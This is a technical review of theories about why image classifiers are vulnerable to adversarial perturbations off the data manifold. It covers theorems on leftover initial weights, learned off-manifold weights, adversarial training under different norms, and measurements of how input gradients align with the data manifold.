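On the data, y is always zero, so the weights w_y have no effect on the training loss and gradient descent leaves them at their initial values. The off-manifold part of the trained model's input gradient equals w_y, so the random initialization alone determines it.

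Real data are not perfectly flat. Suppose instead that y is noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the target. There is now a single best w_y, which would be zero with unlimited data. With N data points, the noise has a chance correlation of about 1/√N with the part of the target that x doesn't predict. Because y is only about σ in size, using this correlation takes a weight 1/σ times larger, so the best w_y is of order 1/(σ√N). At σ = 0.01, the off-manifold weight can be of order 1 even with 10,000 data points.

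Small noise also makes training slow. The loss has curvature proportional to σ² in the w_y direction, but the step size must be small enough for the much stronger curvature in the w_x direction, so the time to reach the best w_y grows as 1/σ². He and colleagues prove versions of both results for linear networks with many layers. In their experiments, ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones to reduce the off-manifold gradient.

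### A theorem for data in a linear subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢᵀx),

whose sign gives the predicted class. They make the following assumptions:

- The data lie exactly in a linear subspace of dimension d, which leaves g = D − d off-manifold dimensions. The data may otherwise have any structure.
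- The entries of each wᵢ start as independent normal variables with variance 1/D, a standard choice.
- Each uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, so training changes only the first layer.
- Gradient descent, in its full or stochastic form, minimises the logistic loss.

Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the off-manifold part (I − P)wᵢ never changes. At a data point x, only the active neurons contribute to the gradient, meaning those with a positive input:

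(I − P)∇f(x) = Σ over active i of uᵢ(I − P)wᵢ.

Which neurons are active at x depends only on the on-manifold parts of their weights. The terms in this sum are therefore still independent random vectors, however long training lasts. If a fraction q of the neurons is active, the sum has an expected squared length of qg/D. The theorem gives a lower bound of

‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖ ≥ √(qg/2D)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16). For example, take 784-pixel inputs in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half the neurons active. The off-manifold gradient then has a typical length of 0.69 and almost certainly exceeds 0.49. The bound depends on the share of dimensions that are off-manifold and not on the number of training points, so more data of the same kind would not help.

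A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. A second theorem constructs one. Its perturbation points along the sum of (I − P)wᵢ over all neurons with negative uᵢ, minus the same sum over those with positive uᵢ. This raises the inputs of neurons that vote for the negative class and lowers the inputs of the others. The direction does not depend on x, so one direction works against every point that the network labels positive, and its reverse works against every point labelled negative. The length needed is at most

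8√2 × |f(x)|/q′ × √(D/g),

where q′ is the fraction of neurons that are active at x and vote against its present label.

This result describes how the perturbation scales, but it is of little use as a numerical guarantee. The proof requires g to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²D). With 784 pixels and a 32-dimensional subspace, that allows at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof technique, and their experiments use much wider networks.

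### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover initial weights cause the fragility, starting with smaller weights should reduce it. Let β be the standard deviation of the initial weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the off-manifold gradient is at most β√(2qg), a bound proportional to β. Reducing β from the standard 1/√D to 1/(D√2) lowers the bound to 1/√D. For images with D = 784 pixels, the initial weights are then about 40 times smaller than usual.

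Weight decay has the same effect through a different mechanism. The training data contribute no gradient to the off-manifold weights, so only the penalty changes them. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies these weights by 1 − ηλ. At η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, for example, they shrink to 37% of their starting size after 10,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on seven points along a line in the plane, this time training all layers. After ordinary training, the decision boundary ran close to the line, so a small step off the line changed the predicted label. This resembles the "dimpled manifold" picture of adversarial examples, in which the boundary stays close to the data. When they divided the initial weights by three or added an ℓ2 penalty, the boundary crossed the line much more steeply.

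A larger experiment used a three-layer network and MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. The researchers divided the first layer's initial weights by various factors, trained the network, and measured how far PGD had to move 200 points to change their predicted labels. Smaller initial weights increased this distance for off-manifold and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the data subspace. Points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions gave the same pattern.

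This is direct evidence for part of the causal claim. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity made the networks harder to attack without any adversarial training, and on-manifold sensitivity barely changed. But the projection had forced the images into an exact linear subspace, where off-manifold sensitivity can be reduced without any trade-off.

### When training creates the off-manifold weights

Haldar and colleagues locate the fragility in weights that the network learns. In their model the data form several clusters, each with a single label. A point in cluster r has the form

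x̃ = Mx + ζᵣ + ω,

where x is a d-dimensional signal, M places it in the D-dimensional input space, ζᵣ is a random shift shared by the whole cluster, and ω is a little noise. The entries of ζᵣ have standard deviation τ. Each cluster therefore lies near its own flat sheet, and the sheets are parallel.

They consider a network with one hidden layer and train both layers to convergence. Under the logistic loss, the direction of the weights then approaches a solution of the maximum-margin problem, which looks for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. At such a solution, each neuron's weight vector wⱼ is a weighted sum of training inputs. It splits into two parts:

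- The "authentic weights" Pwⱼ carry the information in the signal x.
- The "volatile biases" (I − P)wⱼ come only from the cluster shifts and the noise.

All points in a cluster share the same shift, so apart from the noise, the volatile part adds the same amount to a neuron's input for every point in the cluster, as a bias term would. An attacker can change that amount by moving the input off the sheet.

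The main theorem shows that, with high probability, an off-manifold perturbation changes the label of a typical point and has an ℓ∞ size of order

d√(log g)/(cgτ),

where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. The assumptions limit the total length of the shifts, about τ√D, as the ambient dimension grows. If that length stays fixed, the bound falls roughly as √(log g/g), which goes to zero. Increasing g a hundredfold makes the bound about eight times smaller. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation levels off instead. The attack needs about the same total length in high dimensions, but it can spread that length over more pixels.

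This model also has on-manifold perturbations, and their ℓ2 length is comparable to that of the off-manifold ones or slightly smaller. Off-manifold attacks have a clear advantage only in the ℓ∞ norm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the related objection that the dimension gap can't be the full explanation, because real networks also have adversarial examples on the manifold.

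Data with a few dozen intrinsic dimensions could not satisfy the theorem's assumptions because of the constants they contain, so simulations matter as well. Haldar and colleagues generated 1,000 points with 100 intrinsic dimensions and looked for the weakest attack that cut accuracy to 10%. As they raised the ambient dimension D, weaker ℓ2 attacks sufficed, and a smaller share of each unrestricted perturbation lay on the manifold. For a random direction, that share is d/D, where d is the intrinsic dimension, so it also falls as D grows. When they held D at 2,000 and raised d, the network became more robust.

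### Does the effect survive long training?

Haldar and colleagues argue that the effect in Melamed and colleagues' theorem disappears at convergence. In that setting every training input lies in the subspace, so any weighted sum of them does too, and a maximum-margin solution has no off-manifold part.

This result is compatible with the proof that the off-manifold weights never change, though the two seem to conflict. The logistic loss keeps falling as the network's outputs grow, so the on-manifold weights can grow without limit. The off-manifold weights stay the same size, so their share of the total shrinks toward zero. Melamed and colleagues' bound on the perturbation is consistent with this because the bound grows in proportion to the output |f(x)|.

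This convergence is extremely slow. Melamed and colleagues estimate that, after any number of steps polynomial in D, the outputs for the points with the smallest margin are at most of order log²D. Nobody trains long enough for convergence to make the leftover weights irrelevant. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation still matters in practice but deny that it is the main cause of off-manifold attacks.

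Their simulations support their claims, at least for their own data model. In one experiment they cut the initial weights to 1% of the usual size, and in another they trained with strong weight decay. Both changes improved robustness slightly, but the networks remained about as vulnerable off the manifold. At the stated settings, 500 steps of weight decay would shrink an untrained weight to 0.7% of its starting value, so leftover initial weights cannot explain the remaining vulnerability.

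The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about the data. If the off-manifold part of every input is zero, training doesn't change the weights that act on it, so they keep their random initial values. If that part differs between classes, as the cluster shifts do, the model learns new off-manifold weights that use the difference. Real images probably have some off-manifold directions of each kind.

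### Directions with a little variance

Compressing images with PCA before training removes redundant dimensions but has not made networks robust, which suggests that those dimensions are not the whole problem. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) try to explain why PCA falls short by redefining "off-manifold" to mean directions in which the data vary only slightly.

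Such directions can still matter for classification. Wing length separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, and in those cases the presence of a beak identifies the bird. Here wing length is the high-variance feature and the beak is the low-variance feature. Gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly, for the reason He and colleagues give. If the standard deviations in the two directions are σ∥ and σ⊥, the low-variance weights take about (σ∥/σ⊥)² times as long to converge. Meanwhile, the network may already classify every training example correctly, with a boundary that passes very close to some of them.

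If this explanation is right, ordinary training should produce robust networks if it runs long enough or if the optimiser corrects for the difference in curvature. On MNIST, 1,000 epochs with such an optimiser gave about 80% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% at 8/255, higher than many adversarially trained networks achieve.

These figures should be treated with caution because the experiments used only one attack, PGD. After thousands of epochs, a network's outputs can be so confident that the gradient of its loss, which PGD relies on, almost vanishes. PGD may then miss adversarial examples. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's activations using statistics from each batch of data.

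### Curved manifolds and deep networks

Both theorems assume that the tangent space is the same at every data point. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem. Curvature weakens the basic argument because a direction that is off-manifold at one image may be on-manifold at another. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but its points span the plane, so training affects the weights in both directions.

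Only directions outside the span of the entire dataset are completely untrained, and the span has many more dimensions than the intrinsic dimension suggests. Neighbour-based methods estimate that MNIST has about 15 dimensions, but Melamed and colleagues needed 153 principal components to capture 95% of its variance. The theorems do not cover directions that only some images use.

The theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer. Melamed and colleagues repeated the seven-point experiment with five layers and got similar boundaries, which is encouraging but far from a proof. The theorems are also harder to extend to convolutional networks, which use the same small filters at every position. The first-layer weights applied to an empty background are also applied to the object, so training changes them.

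### Adding dimensions to real images

Experiments on real images therefore test the prediction about dimension more than the theory behind it. Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156. As the border grew, smaller ℓ2 attacks could fool a convolutional network, until the effect levelled off as the theorem predicts. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks also fell, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

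They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels multiplied the ambient dimension by 25, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. All the networks had about 99% clean accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

The resolution result may have a simpler explanation, because at a fixed ℓ∞ budget, 25 times as many pixels allow a perturbation five times as long in ℓ2 norm, whatever the shape of the data. The border experiment with ℓ2 attacks avoids this problem and is better evidence for the dimension gap. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to construct as input dimension grows,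 across many datasets and architectures. It leaves open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, added dimensions inside CIFAR-10 images by spreading the pixels apart and filling the gaps with a constant value. Their main experiment enlarged the images from 32 × 32 to 160 × 160. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers then reset the inserted pixels in the attacked images to their constant value and left the original pixels as the attack had changed them. Accuracy recovered to 88.11%.

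Bai and colleagues conclude that the network achieves its higher accuracy by creating steep loss gradients along the inserted dimensions, and that these dimensions account for almost all of its vulnerability. The reset shows that this attack depended on the inserted pixels, but the broader conclusion is doubtful for several reasons.

The ordinary network's accuracy under PGD was already 0.07%, so the experiment couldn't detect a loss of robustness. The inserted pixels make up 96% of the expanded image, so an ℓ∞ attack that changed every pixel equally would put 96% of its squared length there. The attack also didn't account for the reset. One that did could have concentrated on the original pixels, so the 88% doesn't establish that the network is stable to changes in those pixels.

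The recovery also depends on how the inserted pixels line up with the network's first layer, which moves its filters across the image in steps of a fixed size, called the stride. When the spacing of the original pixels equalled the stride, resetting the inserted pixels restored almost no accuracy. With both equal to 2, accuracy after the reset was 0.01%, although clean accuracy was 95.13%. Clean accuracy can therefore improve even when the reset doesn't remove the vulnerability.

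## Why would a penalty that treats all directions alike act mainly off the manifold?

An ℓ2 attack treats all directions alike, yet the geometric explanation predicts that adversarial training mostly removes off-manifold sensitivity. The proposed reason is that the training objective also rewards fitting the labels, which requires the model's output to change along the manifold but not off it.

### Splitting the gradient

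Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this argument for a penalty on the squared ℓ2 length of the input gradient. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and the training objective becomes

E[ L(f(x), y) + λ‖P∇f(x)‖² + λ‖(I − P)∇f(x)‖² ],

where λ is the strength of the penalty.

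To tell two classes apart, a model's output must change somewhere between them, so shrinking the on-manifold term too far raises the loss L. A flexible enough model can reduce the off-manifold term to zero without changing any prediction on the data, because the data don't extend in those directions. If this argument is right, a model that becomes more robust *along* the manifold will fit the training data less well and make more errors on new data.

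Linear regression shows how uneven the effect of an even penalty can be. Suppose the input directions are uncorrelated and the data have variance σᵢ² in direction i. Adding λ‖w‖² to the average squared error multiplies the best weight in that direction by

σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ).

With λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 9%, and a direction with no variance keeps nothing. Real images probably vary a little in many directions, so the change from weights that are mostly kept to weights that are mostly removed should be gradual. The penalty also shrinks the weights of some low-variance directions that help identify the class, like the beak in Haldar and colleagues' example of birds and insects.

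The argument also applies to ℓ2 adversarial training, at least where the gradient approximation holds. The penalty there is the gradient's length rather than its squared length, but both grow with the off-manifold part, so removing that part still lowers the penalty without worsening the fit to the data.

Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks. Their argument assumes that training can adjust the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a model independently. This is true of a linear model when the manifold is flat. But a network uses the same weights for every image, so on a curved manifold, reducing off-manifold sensitivity at one image could worsen the fit at another.

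They also point out that some on-manifold changes are unrelated to the label. In photographs of birds, the background varies, so changing it can keep an image on the manifold, but the background may carry no information about the species. They call the informative part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor. A model can ignore the distractor without fitting the labels any worse, so the penalty should remove sensitivity to it as well. They prove that the gradients of the Bayes classifier, the classifier with the lowest possible error, lie within the signal. Strictly, then, the argument separates directions that help to predict the label from directions that don't. This matches the split between on-manifold and off-manifold directions only if all the variation in the data helps to predict the label, which they think is roughly true of MNIST.

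### A worked example with two points

Take two data points in the plane, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Both lie on the line through the origin in the direction (2, 1), so this line is the manifold and (−1, 2) is the off-manifold direction. A linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits both labels exactly when

2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many weights satisfy this equation, and they differ only in their off-manifold part.

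Suppose gradient descent on the squared error starts at w = (−1, 2). Each step adds a multiple of (2, 1), because both training points lie along that direction. The starting weights give a score of 0 at both points, and adding 0.2 × (2, 1) brings the scores to 1 and −1. Training therefore ends at (−0.6, 2.2), and the off-manifold part of the starting weights is unchanged. Melamed and colleagues analyse this mechanism in ReLU networks.

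The score at each point has size 1, so the smallest perturbation that brings it to zero has size 1/‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The table compares three exact fits.

| Weights | How they arise | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | Off-manifold share of the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 2.2) | Gradient descent from (−1, 2) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 96% |
| (0.4, 0.2) | Smallest ℓ2 norm | 2.24 | 1.67 | 0% |
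| (0.5, 0) | Smallest ℓ1 norm | 2.00 | 2.00 | 20% |

The ordinarily trained model is fragile because its decision boundary makes an angle of only 11° with the data line. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* credits Tanay and Griffin with proposing in 2016 that such tilted boundaries are a general cause of adversarial examples.

To see what ℓ2 adversarial training does here, write the weights as s units along the data line and t units at right angles to it. The adversarial squared error at either point is

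(|1 − √5 s| + ε√(s² + t²))².

In this case the splitting argument is a proof. The off-manifold weight t appears only in the penalty, so the best value is t = 0 for any budget above zero. The on-manifold weight s appears in both the penalty and the error term. For small budgets the error term dominates, so s stays at 1/√5, which fits the labels exactly. The resulting model is (0.4, 0.2), which has the largest possible ℓ2 distance to the boundary.

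As in the earlier example with one data point, the exact fit is best only up to a threshold budget, which is √5 (about 2.24) by the theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues. At that budget, the ℓ2 balls around the two points touch at the origin, and beyond it all the weights drop to zero.

### The result depends on the attack's norm

For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). The splitting argument no longer works because the ℓ1 norm of a vector is not a sum of separate contributions from its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. For example, adding the off-manifold vector (0.1, −0.2) to (0.4, 0.2) gives (0.5, 0), which leaves the fit unchanged and lowers the ℓ1 norm from 0.6 to 0.5. For budgets up to 2, adversarial training therefore produces (0.5, 0), which is the most robust model against ℓ∞ attacks and has an off-manifold part.

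This is a counterexample to the general claim that adversarial training aligns gradients with the data. From this starting point, ℓ∞ training does align the model much better than ordinary training, with an off-manifold share of 20% instead of 96%. But some off-manifold sensitivity remains because it helps against the attack, and longer training would not remove it.

How much off-manifold weight remains depends on how the manifold lies relative to the pixel axes. If some pixels are blank in every image, any weight on them adds to the ℓ1 norm without improving the fit, so ℓ∞ training removes it completely. Training is not guaranteed to completely remove weight along off-manifold directions that mix many pixels, such as speckles laid over an object.

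The loss function and the optimiser matter too. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies linear classifiers with an exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss late in training. It proves that adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin after the attack has moved every training point. In the two-point example, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget ε below 1 moves (2, 1) to (2 − ε, 1 − ε), and the weights converge to that direction. At ε = 0.5 they are proportional to (3, 1), with an off-manifold share of 2%. From ε = 1 until the balls around the two points touch at ε = 2, the weights point along (1, 0) and the share is 20%, so a larger ℓ∞ budget can make the gradient less aligned with the data.

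Li and colleagues find that, under an ℓ2 attack, adversarial and ordinary training approach the same direction at very different speeds. After T steps, the error in direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T with adversarial training and as 1/log T with ordinary training, which is too slow to matter in practice. The faster rate requires a perturbation budget close to the largest one that still leaves the classes separable.

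*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that the optimiser alone can determine the norm in which a linear classifier is most robust. On separable data, ordinary gradient descent converges to the classifier most robust to ℓ2 attacks, while coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, converges to the one most robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Neither needs adversarial examples. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) show that an adversarially trained linear classifier minimises a weighted sum of two norms, one set by the optimiser and the other by the attack. The attack's norm gets more weight as the attack budget grows.

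### Most of the space near the manifold lies outside the training balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, 2018) accept that off-manifold directions are a main source of adversarial examples but doubt that adversarial training deals with them. They trained ordinary networks to separate two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. In the plane, 88% of the attack perturbations pointed within 10° of the off-manifold direction, compared with 11% expected for random directions. With 500 off-manifold dimensions the figure was 93%, but nearly every random direction would also qualify, so this is not evidence that the attacks favor off-manifold directions.

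They object that adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the training images. An attacker may start from any point on the manifold, so the classifier must give the right label throughout a tube, the set of all points within ε of the manifold.

Let the manifold have d dimensions and volume V, let g be the number of off-manifold dimensions, and let N be the number of training points. If ε is small enough for the manifold's curvature, the balls cover at most a share of the tube that scales as

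(2π/g)^(d/2) × Nε^d/V.

For a fixed training set, this share goes to zero as g grows, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer surface. A point at height h above the manifold is inside a ball only if a training image is within √(ε² − h²) of the spot directly below it. When h is close to ε, that distance is close to zero.

Consider a flat two-dimensional manifold with one training point for every two units of area and ε = 1. The balls cover the whole manifold, but with 10 off-manifold dimensions they cover at most 26% of the tube around it, and with 500 at most 0.6%.

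Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. When the data are dense, the region closest to each training point extends far off the manifold, so the correct label does too. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension d, they prove that a method which guarantees correct labels only inside balls around the training points needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbours for the same robustness. At d = 20 that is a factor of about 1,000. The balls in this theorem reach halfway to the other class, which is the size most favourable to that method.

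They also tested real adversarial training on two parallel planes, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still fooled the network, and they became easier to find as the number of off-manifold dimensions grew. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points made the network more robust, but it remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors.

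### No single boundary is best for every norm

The same paper proves a more general version of the conflict in the two-point example. One class is a sphere and the other is a larger sphere with the same centre. The boundary most robust to ℓ2 attacks is a third sphere halfway between them. The boundary most robust to ℓ∞ attacks has a different shape and in places comes very close to the inner sphere. With radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the paper's formula puts it within about 0.1 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1 for the halfway sphere. The ℓ∞ boundary's smallest distance from the inner sphere shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension.

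Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept only 35% accuracy when another group tested it with ℓ2 attacks. That group described the network as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue instead that it learned the right boundary for the attacks it was trained on.

The manifold is the same in both cases, so the shape of the data alone can't determine the most robust classifier. The geometric explanation can make predictions only if it also specifies the attack's norm.

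### What the argument needs in order to survive

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the coverage result for a method that guarantees only correct labels inside the balls, so the result assumes the worst about the space between them. The geometric explanation needs more than this guarantee, because low off-manifold sensitivity at the training images must extend to the rest of the manifold and far enough outward to cover the attack. A linear model meets this requirement automatically because its gradient is the same everywhere. In the two-point example, training on two balls fixes the label of every point in the plane except those on the decision boundary.

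Neural networks seem to partly meet this condition. In the experiment with parallel planes, each test point lay exactly 1 unit from the nearest training points, so any step straight off the plane took it outside every ball. If networks behaved arbitrarily there, adversarial training should have given almost no protection. But *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) reports an accuracy of 94% with 10 off-manifold dimensions and 87% with 500, averaged over the attack sizes tested. These averages include very small attacks, which raises them. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers a network's sensitivity at test images too, which supports the same conclusion.

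The 2019 paper tries to close the gaps by letting the attack move each training point anywhere within its Voronoi cell, the region closer to that point than to any other training point. In practice, the researchers only stop the attack from getting closer to a training point of another class. On the planes, this raised average accuracy to 99% with 10 off-manifold dimensions and 92% with 500. On MNIST, their network kept 76.3% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained for a budget of 0.3, fell to 2.6%. Up to 0.3, the two networks were almost equally robust. On CIFAR-10, the new method matched ordinary adversarial training on average but had lower clean accuracy. Gaps between the balls may therefore matter less for photographs than the theory suggests, or the new attack may not fill them well.

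Robustness between the training balls also depends on the optimiser, even when networks satisfy the same condition on the balls themselves. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. They used either gradient descent or sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. Both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.1 percentage points better on average on test images. Without adversarial perturbations, the choice of optimiser made little difference.

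Finally, the network must be large enough to become less sensitive off the manifold without fitting the labels less accurately. For two concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a ReLU network whose boundary stays close to the most robust one needs a number of linear pieces that grows exponentially with the dimension. A smaller network may have to lose accuracy on the data to become robust, even when the off-manifold directions carry no information about the label.

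## Do the gradients of adversarially trained networks lie closer to the data manifold?

On the image datasets where researchers have measured it, adversarial training brings input gradients closer to the data manifold. More of the gradient lies in the tangent space of the estimated manifold, though a large part still lies outside it. It is less clear whether this alignment causes the robustness, because networks trained directly to have aligned gradients range from barely more robust than ordinary networks to about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

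### How to measure alignment

The measurement requires a tangent space at every image. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) obtains one from an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The first compresses an image of D pixels to a short code of d numbers, and the second, the decoder, reconstructs the image from the code. Slightly changing one number in the code changes the image in some direction, and the d directions obtained this way span the tangent space.

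If g is the input gradient of the predicted class's logit and P is the projection onto the tangent space, the alignment is

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖.

The measure is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to that space. A random direction scores about √(d/D), which is the square root of the chance level given in the introduction because the measure uses lengths instead of squared lengths.

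Bordt and colleagues applied the method to two datasets. To make the first, MNIST32, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST, used its decoder to generate new digits from random codes, and labeled them with another network. These 32 × 32 images lie on a 10-dimensional manifold that is known exactly, and the chance level is √(10/1024), or about 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they passed the real photographs through an autoencoder with a 144-number code and used the reconstructions as their dataset, but the manifold in this case is only an estimate.

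A longer code gives more realistic images but also raises the chance level, and when d is close to D, almost every direction counts as on-manifold. The CIFAR-10 code is already several times longer than the intrinsic dimensions of 9 to 32 that Haldar and colleagues estimated.

### Alignment before and after adversarial training

On MNIST32, the average alignment was 0.31 after ordinary training and 0.68 after ℓ2 adversarial training. Squaring these figures shows that approximately 10% of the gradient's squared length lies on the manifold after ordinary training and 46% after adversarial training, compared with 1% by chance.

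After adversarial training, the on-manifold part of the gradient was about nine tenths as long as the off-manifold part, up from about a third. If training had shrunk every part of the gradient by the same factor, the alignment would have stayed at 0.31. The change is good evidence that the regularisation follows the geometry of the data, at least on this dataset. The off-manifold part is still the longer of the two, so adversarial training leaves a lot of off-manifold sensitivity in place.

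Adversarial training improved alignment on all four datasets compared. Ordinary networks have low alignment on photographs, with an average of 0.27 in a sample of CIFAR-10 images, where chance is about 0.2. Bordt and colleagues report that the gradients of ordinary networks are more aligned than chance on all six of their datasets. They give a chance level of 0.20 for one of these, a set of chest X-rays, but the image and code sizes they list imply 0.35.

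They also found that during training on MNIST32, alignment began at the chance level, rose quickly in the first steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this fall. An experiment with random labels suggested that networks learn some of the alignment from the images alone.

The fall is hard to explain if off-manifold sensitivity is only a remnant of the initial weights. Melamed and colleagues' result that training leaves the off-manifold weights unchanged doesn't apply here, because the MNIST32 manifold is curved. On a curved manifold, a weight change that helps with one image can add off-manifold sensitivity at another.

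Bordt and colleagues enlarged the MNIST32 images to 256 × 256 pixels, which adds dimensions around the manifold but keeps its shape. The gradients then aligned less well with the manifold, which fits the idea that a larger dimension gap makes networks more fragile. However, they also switched from a small convolutional network to a ResNet-18, so the added dimensions may not be the only cause.

Higher alignment might partly reflect smoother gradients. Decoders tend to produce smooth images, so the tangent directions are probably smooth patterns too. Any gradient with less pixel-level noise would then overlap with them more. Averaging a network's gradient over noisy copies of an image, a technique called SmoothGrad, improved alignment on most of the datasets without retraining.

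### Perfect accuracy does not imply alignment

Bordt and colleagues prove that accurate classification doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradient aligns with the data manifold. In any ambient dimension above one, there is a manifold and a classifier with no test errors whose gradient lies in the manifold's tangent space at more than 49% of data points and is orthogonal to it at more than 49%.

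In their construction, the data lie on a closed curve with many right-angled turns, which they smooth slightly. Half of the curve runs parallel to the axis of the first coordinate, x₁, and the other half runs at right angles to it. The label is the sign of x₁, and no data lie close to x₁ = 0. The maximum-margin network uses only x₁, so its gradient always points along the x₁ axis. This direction is on-manifold along half of the curve and off-manifold along the rest.

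The example also shows that a robust classifier can have misaligned gradients. Its boundary, the flat surface x₁ = 0, has the widest possible margin. The classifier's gradient is still misaligned on half of the data because the curve bends, so the direction towards the other class sometimes leads off the manifold. On a strongly curved manifold, robustness may therefore require some off-manifold sensitivity.

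### Perceptually aligned gradients

Researchers noticed the alignment by eye before anyone measured it. If you repeatedly adjust an image's pixels along the gradient to raise an ordinary network's score for some class, you usually get a grainy version of the original image, but with an adversarially trained network, the image starts to look like the class. Gradients with this property are called perceptually aligned.

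Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over random noise. The effect is therefore not specific to adversarial training.

The structure people see in these gradients seems related to the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues split gradients and similar maps for MNIST32 images into on-manifold and off-manifold parts and asked 30 students which part looked more structured. The students chose the on-manifold part in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the off-manifold part.

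Srinivas and colleagues explain perceptual alignment by what they call relative off-manifold robustness. They add random noise u to an image, take its off-manifold part u_off, and compare how much each changes the model's output:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²].

They prove that this ratio approaches the off-manifold share of the squared gradient norm as the noise shrinks to zero. Small noise u with standard deviation σ changes the output by about ∇f · u. The average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖² for the full noise and σ²‖(I − P)∇f‖² for its off-manifold part, so σ² cancels in the ratio.

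A model is therefore robust to small off-manifold noise, relative to noise in general, exactly when its gradient is aligned with the manifold. These are two descriptions of the same property, so the theorem does not explain why adversarial training produces it. The theorem also concerns random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the worst direction. Researchers sometimes treat the theorem as describing a causal mechanism. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it as a reason to use adversarially trained networks when measuring distances between images.

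### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues then measured how networks respond to noise on and off the manifold as the strength of robust training increases. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training, and estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space with an autoencoder. All three methods produced the same sequence:

- **Weak robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity falls as training becomes more robust, while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changes. The networks are accurate but still more sensitive off the manifold than on it.
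- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity drops below on-manifold sensitivity, and the networks remain accurate. Their gradients are perceptually aligned.
- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls as well, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

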